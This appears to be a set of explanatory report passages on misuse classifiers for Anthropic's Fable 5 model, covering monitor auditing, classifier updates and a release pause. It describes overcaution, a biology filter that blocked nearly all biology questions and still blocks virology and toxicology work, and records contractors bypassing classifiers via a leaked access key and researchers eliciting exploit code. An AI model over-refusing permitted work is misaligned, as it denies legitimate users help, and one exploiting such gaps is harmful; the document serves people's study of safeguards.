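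Counting the flags on each channel might have exposed the problem much sooner. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, or 200 a day, but the platforms recorded none. Contractors' conversations may be flagged at a different rate from ordinary traffic, but zero flags for a whole channel is suspicious at any plausible rate. An operator can also send a known test message through every channel each day and check that the monitor blocks it.

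A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use one of Anthropic's most capable models for about two weeks with no blocking biology classifiers. thezvi says that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether rather than fooled them.

Deliberate exemptions create a similar risk. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers' output restrictions. This helps legitimate researchers, but each exemption is another setting that can end up applying to the wrong people.

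### Recent changes to Claude's filters

In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Their report had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Because the 99% figure is for one known technique, it is a weak guide to how the classifier handles unreported disguises.

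The biology filter was stricter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. thezvi calls the biology classifiers "draconian". In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology interventions by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now get through, but the filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't rely on the model for research or drug development.

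When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it. Because the user still gets an answer, a false alarm does less harm than it would if the request were refused, so the operator can set a lower threshold for flagging. This works only where the weaker model can't give dangerous help itself.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with development. Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Fable 5, blocking nearly all biology because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.
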